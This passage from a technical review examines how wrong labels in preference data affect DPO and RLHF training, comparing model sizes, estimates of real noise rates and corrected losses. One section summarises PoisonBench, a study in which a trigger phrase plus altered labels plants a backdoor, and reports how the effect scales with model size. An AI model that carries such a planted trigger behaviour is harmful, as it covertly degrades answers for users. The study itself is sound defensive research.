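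A fourth labeller would have shown the difference between random errors and errors that follow a pattern. Suppose this labeller adds a bonus for length to the gold rewards, whereas the Gaussian labeller adds a random error. If differences in length are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, one can set the bonus so that both labellers have the same flip rate, overall and at every reward gap. Counting errors, or checking how close the answers were in reward, would then not distinguish the two labellers.

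DPO can't predict the Gaussian labeller's errors from the text, so with enough data they average out. The length bonus is predictable, so with enough data the model would learn to write longer answers. If the bonus and the true reward differences are both normally distributed, a bonus that produced 20% errors would need a standard deviation 73% as large as that of the true differences. Training would therefore strongly favour longer answers even with 80% of the labels correct.

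## Whether larger models tolerate noise better

Most measurements of how much noise hurts performance come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but developers deploy much larger ones. If larger models tolerate wrong labels better, these measurements overstate the harm to deployed models. Only a few studies have trained models of different sizes on noisy preference data, and their results conflict.

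### Why size could help or hurt

A larger model starts preference training with more knowledge. If it already represents the difference between correct and incorrect claims clearly, a modest number of correct labels can teach it which kind people prefer, and a flipped label then contradicts a well-supported pattern. This is consistent with Im and Li's analysis, in which a model's ranking can withstand more flipped labels when its representations of similar prompts cluster more tightly.

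A larger model also has more capacity to memorise. It can learn that Venus was the chosen answer to one prompt while still generally preferring correct facts, and with enough passes over the data it could fit every flipped pair this way. The harm depends on whether the memorised mistakes also affect its answers to similar prompts.

The bound for rDPO grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, even when the labels are clean. Label flips multiply it by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ at every model size, so the bound gives no reason to expect the relative effect of noise to depend on size.

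### GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogues

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They report how much each method raised the fine-tuned starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
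| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The researchers injected no flips in this experiment. The 10% flip rate they list for rDPO and cDPO is a setting of the loss. They tried rDPO with settings from 10% to 40% and kept the best-performing one. DPO's larger gain on Llama 2 therefore shows only that this model improved more on the unaltered dataset, which has an unknown number of wrong labels. Even that comparison is rough, because Llama 2 13B Chat judged GPT-2's answers and GPT-4 judged Llama 2's.

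The gap between rDPO and DPO looks more informative, because both methods used the same labels. It was 2.1 points for GPT-2 (10% of DPO's gain) and 5.4 points for Llama 2 (12%). If the gap measured DPO's loss from noise, that loss would be about the same proportion of the gain at both sizes.

However, rDPO would differ from DPO even on perfect labels. At a setting of 10%, it adds 0.125 to every pair's weight, while cDPO subtracts 0.1, so rDPO keeps pushing the model after DPO's weights have shrunk. In both models, cDPO gained least and rDPO most, as one would expect from these weights alone. The test may also have used only 166 prompts, since all three Llama 2 figures are multiples of 1/166. In that case, rDPO's advantage over DPO would be about nine prompts.

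### From 1 billion to 8 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with 20% and 40% of the labels flipped, using errors that depended on the pair. When the flipped share rose from 20% to 40%, plain DPO's accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for Pythia, 9.3 for Mistral and 8.9 for Llama. The smallest model therefore lost the fewest percentage points.

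But at 20% flips, Pythia's accuracy was only 8.6 points above chance, so it had little room to fall. At 40%, it kept 22% of that margin, while Mistral kept 56% of its margin and Llama kept 63%. By this measure, the larger models tolerated noise much better.

Xu and colleagues give no clean-label results for the two larger models, but the accuracy of their corrected method, FA-DPO, can serve as a substitute. It barely changed between 20% and 40% flips, and on Pythia it was slightly higher than plain DPO's accuracy without injected flips. The table shows how many percentage points plain DPO scored below FA-DPO on the same flipped data.

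| Model | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11.1 | 18.9 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.7 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 12.4 |

The larger models again do better in the accuracy columns, but not in the win-rate columns. With 40% of labels flipped, plain DPO's shortfall was smallest on Pythia, which barely distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones. Mistral and Llama are close in size, but their win rates differ by more than 10 points in both columns.

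These runs differed in several ways besides model size. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia without LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the larger models with LoRA at $10^{-5}$. They also used a different judge for Pythia. The flipped pairs may have differed too, because some of the features they list for predicting flips come from the model being trained, such as the probability it assigns to each answer.

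Two other comparisons gave different results. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B lost almost the same amount of accuracy under DPO, but both ended near chance, so a training setup that badly damaged both models could have hidden an effect of size. Wu's larger reward model, Gemma 2 2B, kept its reward margin better than the smaller DeBERTa did, but this may only be because its training stopped further from fully fitting the data.

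Liang and colleagues tested two models of about the same size, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. On Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, Llama 2 lost 8 points more than Mistral. Because models of similar size can differ this much, an 8-point difference between a small model from one family and a large one from another would be weak evidence that size affects noise tolerance.

Their results also contain some direct evidence of memorisation. They compared the DPO loss on flipped and correct pairs while training Llama 2 on summaries. The two distributions were similar, and the gap between them narrowed during training, as would happen if the model were gradually fitting the wrong labels. Only about 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were flipped. Repeating this measurement on a smaller Llama would show whether the gap narrows faster in the larger model.

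### Deliberately wrong labels at 0.5 to 32 billion parameters

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They used DPO to train 22 models, several from the same families, on preference data that an attacker had altered. The attack had two versions, and both used the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as a trigger.

In the version closest to label noise, they altered 5% of UltraFeedback. They took pairs in which one answer was better on a particular quality, such as helpfulness, swapped the labels and added the trigger. Where possible, they chose pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, to make the swaps harder to notice. They then used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to score answers to prompts with the trigger, and measured attack success as the drop in score compared with answers from a model trained on unaltered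 data.

The other version altered 3% of Anthropic's dialogues by rewriting the chosen answer to mention a name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. Attack success was the increase in how often the model mentioned that name or topic after the trigger. The table includes every model family with at least two sizes in the main results and gives the average over four targets for each version. Scores are listed in the same order as the model sizes.

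| Family | Parameters, billions | Swapped labels | Inserted mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 16.3, 23.3, 27.4, 27.6, 30.9, 33.5 | 8.0, 29.2, 15.7, 31.0, 78.3, 54.0 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 13.1, 17.3 | 9.7, 15.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 20.1, 24.9 | 10.6, 8.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4, 14 | 24.5, 28.7 | 36.8, 81.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6, 9 | 24.1, 26.9 | 2.3, 0.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 | 20.2, 24.0 | 66.9, 12.0 |

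Fu and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't reliably protect a model, and their results for inserted mentions are mixed. For swapped labels, however, the damage increased with size in all six model families, and at every step from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest.

Only 5% of the labels were wrong overall, but every altered label on a prompt with the trigger favored the worse answer. The data therefore contained a consistent rule, which was to give the worse answer whenever the trigger appeared, and a better learner should pick it up more fully. Random flips contain no such rule, so the result above is not evidence that larger models tolerate them less well. On prompts without the trigger, the average score for the targeted qualities changed by less than 1.5 points at every size, so the models also learned when the rule applied.

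Larger models probably write better answers after clean training, so their scores can fall further, which may explain part of the increase. Dividing each drop by the model's score after clean training would show how much of the trend remains.

The result matters more for systematic errors, such as a shared preference for longer answers, which larger models may learn from fewer examples. If so, increasing model size could reduce the harm from careless mistakes but make shared biases worse. However, a bias differs from a trigger because it conflicts with the true preference on ordinary prompts, where the model also sees correct labels.

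Losses that treat all pairs alike offered limited protection. In a test on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's dialogues, average attack success was 30.0 under DPO, 28.6 under rDPO and 22.7 under IPO. But IPO also changed the scores most on prompts without the trigger.

### Why separate papers can't fill the gap

Comparing experiments that each tested one model size doesn't show a consistent benefit from size. On UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 15.5 points and one with 3 billion lost 3.3. But with 20% flipped, both 7-billion-parameter models lost more than the 3-billion one.

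The opponent, the judge and the training recipe changed along with model size in these experiments. Any of these differences could outweigh an effect of size, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects from that of size when each size was tested with a different combination.

### The largest models tested

In these studies, the largest models with flip-rate curves for written answers are Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Im and Li tested the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, but they measured how well it ranked very short answers. Ye and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a small model's unreliable labels, but they did not test a series of known flip rates.

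Fu and colleagues come closest to a curve for a larger model. They varied the share of altered pairs from 0.01% to 5% and fitted exponential curves to the results. In these fits, each additional percentage point multiplied mentions of Tesla by about 2.6 for Phi-2, 4.2 for Llama 3 8B and 4.7 for Qwen1.5 14B. The effect grew faster in the larger models, but the three models come from different families, and the altered pairs again taught a consistent rule.

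Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the models' sizes. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It has almost 100 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models, and uses about five times as many for each token. Extrapolating a flip-rate curve that far would require knowing how the curve changes with model size, which these experiments don't show.

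### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would use one model family at several sizes. Qwen2.5 is a practical choice because Fu and colleagues have run DPO on six of its models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Every model would get the same fine-tuning data and preference pairs. The experimenter would flip 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 45% of the labels, with each larger set of flips including all the smaller ones, so that results don't differ between noise levels merely because different pairs are wrong.

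The experimenter would then compare each noisy model, and its starting model, head-to-head with the clean-label model of the same size. The best learning rate may depend on model size, so the experimenter should tune it for each size and save several checkpoints.

One could test whether large models memorise more by comparing how often each model misranks the flipped training pairs with how often it misranks similar held-out pairs. Repeating the whole test with length-biased errors at the same overall rates would show whether size has opposite effects on random and patterned noise.

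The number of training runs is the main obstacle. If results vary between seeds by 3.1 points, as DPO's did in *PLC-DPO*, three seeds per setting would reliably reveal a difference in loss between two sizes only if it exceeded about 7 points. Ten seeds would lower that threshold to about 4 points, but testing six sizes at five flip rates and a clean baseline would then take 360 training runs. A team with a limited budget would learn more from repeated runs of three sizes at two or three flip rates than from a single run of every setting.

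## Noise in real datasets and what correcting for it gains

A developer can read an expected loss off a flip-rate curve only if they know how many labels in the real dataset are wrong. The usual estimate is 20% to 40%, a range that Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier papers. This range measures how often two labellers disagree, and the share of wrong labels is probably lower. Several filters and corrected losses also improve models trained on data without injected flips. They may be correcting for wrong labels, but there are other explanations.

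### Where "20% to 40%" comes from

The range summarises ten results for three kinds of labeller.

| Labeller | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judge | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judge | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judge | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judge | Anthropic HH | about 30% |
| AI judge | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward model | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
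| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward model | WebGPT | 35% |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Only the top row concerns human labels. The others concern AI judges and reward models, so they don't give the noise rate of human annotations.

Gao and colleagues call a label noisy when it contradicts the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. But most of these prompts are open-ended and have no answer key. The only available standard is another labeller's preference, and when two labellers differ, either may be wrong.

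### From disagreement to error

Suppose two annotators make independent mistakes at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad 1-2d = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

If each is wrong on 15% of pairs, they disagree on 25.5%. This is the same rule that combines two rounds of random flips. When both annotators are equally reliable, it gives an error rate of

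$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2},$$

which is 11% for 20% disagreement, 18% for 30% and 28% for 40%. The 19% to 37% for people on MT-Bench would correspond to error rates of 11% to 25%.

The difference between the error rate and the disagreement rate matters most when the rates are high. If 40% of labels are wrong, a developer needs 25 times as many labels as with clean data. If two equally reliable annotators disagree on 40% of pairs, the developer needs 5 times as many.

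Accounting for ties lowers the estimated error rate further. When two answers are equally good, two annotators who have to choose will disagree half the time, and neither is wrong. If one pair in ten is a tie, as in HelpSteer3, ties alone produce 5 percentage points of disagreement.

A shared bias has the opposite effect. Suppose two annotators both choose a worse but longer answer on 10% of pairs, and each independently errs on 10% of the rest. Each is wrong on 19% of pairs, but they disagree on only 16%. The disagreement rate is therefore an upper limit on the error rate only if the errors are independent.

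### Asking GPT-4 twelve times

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at which pairs the disagreements occur in. They trained a reward model on Anthropic HH and sorted 512 of the training pairs by the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. They then had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair 12 times.

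Among the fifth of pairs with the largest difference, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and it agreed with 83% of the original labels. Among the fifth with the smallest difference, its verdicts often changed between attempts, and it agreed with fewer than half of the labels. Each fifth contains only about 100 pairs, so the agreement rate in the fifth with the smallest difference is compatible with chance.

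Even among the clearest pairs, 17% of the labels contradicted GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the annotators made independent errors at the same rate, about 9% of these labels would be wrong. This calculation means little for the least clear pairs, because many of them may have no better answer.

Repeated judgements by one model also measure only its consistency. If GPT-4 prefers long answers, it can give the same biased verdict 12 times.

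Getting enough independent human judgements would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the share of people who prefer one answer over the other takes up to 97 labels per pair, for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The trained model's margins are a cheaper but weak indicator of close calls. *PLC-DPO* assigns each pair a "tie" weight that is larger when the margin is small. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most judged the pair a tie.

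### Removing the close calls

If many wrong labels are on pairs whose answers are close in quality, discarding those pairs should help. Gao and colleagues tested this with their simulated labellers. They used the gold reward model to compute the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer is preferred, and kept only pairs where it exceeded a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed more than half of the pairs. It still raised the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks when the errors came from the stochastic or the Gaussian labeller. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. On summaries with 20% noise, the stochastic labeller is wrong on about 18% of pairs at that difference and on a smaller share when the difference is larger.

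The filter did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. At a threshold of 0.99, it hurt performance for every kind of noise because too little data remained.

Gao and colleagues' filter had an unrealistic advantage, since it used the same gold scores that defined the correct labels. A developer with access to such scores could simply correct every label. Lin and colleagues tested a more realistic filter, which relies on a reward model trained on the noisy data itself:

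1. They trained a reward model on all the pairs.
2. They ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between its two scores.
3. They kept the top 40% to 90% and trained a new reward model on those.
4. They ran PPO with the new reward model.

For DPO, they ranked the pairs by the difference in implicit reward instead. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen answers in Anthropic HH. The table gives the win rates in per cent, with the best-scoring subset of each type.

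| Training | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

Training on the best filtered subsets, which contained 40% to 60% of the pairs, beat training on the full dataset by 5 to 11 points. The true gains are probably smaller, because Lin and colleagues picked the best of several subset sizes by test result. With about 500 test prompts, that choice alone could add two or three points. On Mistral, even training on a random subset beat training on the full dataset by 4.5 points.

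The gain may also come partly from wider score differences, not only from fewer wrong labels. The Llama 2 reward models trained on filtered data ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others, but they gave the two answers in a pair more widely separated scores. Unless the PPO implementation rescales rewards, wider score differences have the same effect as a lower $\beta$. A developer might get part of the gain by lowering $\beta$ and keeping all the data.

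The filter also can't find a wrong label on a clear pair, because it ignores which answer the label marks as better. The cleaning in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* targeted incorrect preferences as well as ambiguous ones, and it made PPO more stable.

### The Zephyr study that found no effect

By contrast, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, reported no correlation between label quality and performance when they trained Zephyr 7B with DPO at flip rates from 0% to 75%. Their main dataset, GAIR, has 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, with preferences from people and GPT-4 Turbo.

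An appendix repeats the test on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 100,000 Reddit pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). The table shows mean scores over four runs on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.75 before this training.

| DPO training data | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIR, GPT-4 Turbo labels | 6.99 | 6.96 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 6.98 |
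| GAIR, human labels | 6.72 | 6.76 | 6.73 | 6.70 | 6.58 |
| UltraFeedback | 7.23 | 6.87 | 6.69 | 6.40 | 5.93 |
| SHP | 6.44 | 6.45 | 6.27 | 6.24 | 5.66 |

(The appendix gives the flip rate for the middle UltraFeedback and SHP results as 25% in one place and 20% in another.)

The finding holds for GAIR but not for the two larger datasets. On UltraFeedback, the MT-Bench score fell with every increase in the flip rate, and flipping 5% of the labels removed three quarters of the gain from DPO. This early loss is far steeper than in most other experiments, but MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so chance may explain some of the loss.

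The GAIR results provide little evidence about the effects of noise because DPO apparently learned little from the preferences. With human labels, the model scored slightly below its starting point even when no labels were flipped, so there was no gain for wrong labels to reduce. With GPT-4 Turbo labels, it gained about as much with 75% of the labels flipped as with none flipped. At 75%, most labels favor the worse answer, so the preferences can't have raised the score.

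By the end of training on unflipped labels, the DPO loss was 0.02 to 0.03, so the model had fitted almost every label. On such a small dataset, a model can apparently memorise its labels without its answers to other prompts changing much.

The flat result was partly due to $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the main runs. When Devanathan and colleagues lowered it to 0.00625, DPO on the unflipped human labels scored 7.18 instead of 6.72, and flipping 5% of the labels reduced the score to 7.08. They didn't test higher flip rates at the lower $\beta$, where DPO had a gain that noise could reduce.

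The study also compared models trained on the two sources of labels. Three annotators judged 160 answers and preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels 63 times and the one trained on human labels 46 times, with 51 ties. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the result is only slight evidence that the human labels were noisier.

### How much damage corrected losses undo

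Experiments with injected flips measure more directly what correction can achieve. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with five losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates against DPO trained without injected flips. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate.

| Loss | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
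| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO recovered 85% of DPO's loss at 10% flips, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. A decline is to be expected, because its correction varies more from pair to pair as the flip rate rises. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, which fits the theory that label smoothing shrinks preferences a second time. In the Zephyr study, too, cDPO scored below DPO in nearly every comparison.

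At every flip rate, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO trained on the unflipped labels. RW-DPO's rise to 55.1 could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across its three seeds was 2.9 points.

Nishimori and colleagues tested two symmetric losses on Llama 3.2 3B. Their sigmoid loss is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in the labelled direction, and it gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for $m$ and $-m$. For Mercury and Venus with a margin of 2, a correct and a flipped label each get a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.12 and 0.88 under plain DPO. With 20% flips, the average push under the sigmoid loss is still towards Mercury.

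The next table gives win rates against reference answers. The ROPO row uses only that method's loss, without its filtering and resampling.

| Loss | Anthropic HH, 0% | Anthropic HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
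| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss with 40% of labels flipped did about as well as DPO with none flipped. But about half of its lead over DPO at 40% flips was already present without any flips. On UltraFeedback, the lead was 3.0 points without flips and 5.2 at 40%. On Anthropic HH, it was 1.3 points without flips and 2.5 at 40%.

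rDPO recovered practically nothing here, even though it again received the true flip rate. The optimiser may be part of the reason. While margins are near zero, rDPO multiplies every pair's weight by the same factor, $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels most of such a factor. rDPO then behaves like DPO until the margins have grown.

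### What one label can reveal

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO try to identify individual wrong labels, and there is a limit to how well any method can do that. Luo and colleagues derive it for an ideal detector that knows the true reward difference $\Delta$ between two answers and sees one label. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}.$$

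Flipped labels are hard to detect because an unflipped label can also contradict the true order. The table includes the case where 20% of labels are flipped, and its last column gives the share of contradicting labels that are flips. The rest are the labeller's real choices.

| Reward difference | Lowest detection error, equal numbers | Contradicting labels that are flips, 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
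| 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

When two responses differ in reward by 1, a detector that reversed every label favoring the lower-reward response would mostly reverse real choices. Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires a reward difference of about $\log n$ or more in every pair, which is roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. Real datasets contain many pairs with smaller differences, so no method can recover all their flips from one label per pair.

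A method can still correct for much of the noise without identifying each flipped label. rDPO corrects for the average effect of flipped labels, and FA-DPO can learn a pattern that many errors share. Collecting more labels for the same pair also helps, since a second annotator is unlikely to repeat a random mistake.

DPO needs the labeller's occasional choices of the worse answer to learn how large a preference is. Deleting or reversing labels that contradict the model's preference removes those choices. The labels for a pair then become unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. These corrections therefore tend to strengthen preferences the model already has, even if every label they override recorded a real choice.

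### Wrong labels or better training

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat plain DPO by 3.8 and 2.8 points on UltraFeedback with no injected label flips. Correcting errors already in the dataset could explain gains of this size. Nearly a quarter of its labels conflict with the scores of the reward model used to evaluate the answers, and removing about as much noise as flipping 10% of the labels adds would be enough to produce the gains.

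*RE-PO* (2026), which is unrelated to *RePO*, also assumes that real datasets contain many wrong labels. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with weights based on those estimates. With Mistral and Llama 3 models, it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0% over the corresponding uncorrected methods, which included DPO and IPO.

*PLC-DPO* tested RE-PO as a competing method and found no such general advantage. The table shows each model's average win rate against plain DPO over seven sets of prompts, after one epoch of training on UltraFeedback without injected flips.

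| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| RE-PO | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| RSO | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.1 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

Across a wider set of 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, RE-PO averaged 49.2% against DPO. The team had more reason to tune its own method than the competing ones, so these results may understate what RE-PO can do.

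RSO's scores suggest that a method can improve results without correcting labels. RSO is a general alternative to DPO that uses rejection sampling and has no step for detecting wrong labels, yet it did nearly as well as ROPO on the two larger models. ROPO's gain also depended heavily on the data. Over the 57 combinations, it averaged only 46.7% against DPO, with a low of 12.7%.

RW-DPO's detection rates are stronger evidence that its gain came partly from something besides label repair. In Luo and colleagues' runs, it flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a 30% flip rate, removing every flagged pair would leave a dataset with about 25% flips. Judging by plain DPO's scores at different flip rates, that reduction would add 3 or 4 points, but RW-DPO scored 20.6 points higher than DPO.

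Luo and colleagues report that PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's win rates even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. *PLC-DPO* reports better detection. With 20% of labels corrupted, the method gave a flipped pair a higher "flip" weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time. The two teams used different measures. Luo and colleagues also calculated theirs from the final model, so the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training.

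The unexplained gain could come from the model learning stronger preferences. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting contradicted pairs makes the model's margins larger. Leaving out the second epoch lowered their DPO model's win rate by about 12 points, so the model was far from fully trained, and anything that widened its margins faster would have raised its win rate. Training plain DPO on unflipped labels for a third epoch, or at a higher learning rate, would show how much of the corrected methods' lead disappears.

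In Luo and colleagues' simulations without flips, RW-DPO had no such advantage. Its relative error was 0.178, slightly worse than DPO's 0.162. The simulated labels contained no pre-existing flips, and the researchers trained every method to convergence. This removed both possible sources of a gain, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

In *PLC-DPO*, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against DPO on four sets of prompts when trained on unflipped UltraFeedback labels. Without the option to reverse labels, the average fell to 51.6%. This result is also ambiguous, because reversing labels may have corrected errors or strengthened preferences that the model already had.

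The best evidence that the dataset already contained errors is that, among pairs whose labels were not deliberately flipped, PLC-DPO tended to give higher flip weights to those where an independent reward model preferred the rejected answer. A pair with such a disagreement had a higher weight than a pair without one 78% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. To check, several people could relabel a sample of the pairs with the highest flip weights, mixed with ordinary pairs and with the original labels hidden. If their choices contradicted the original labels on the high-weight pairs, those labels would probably be wrong.
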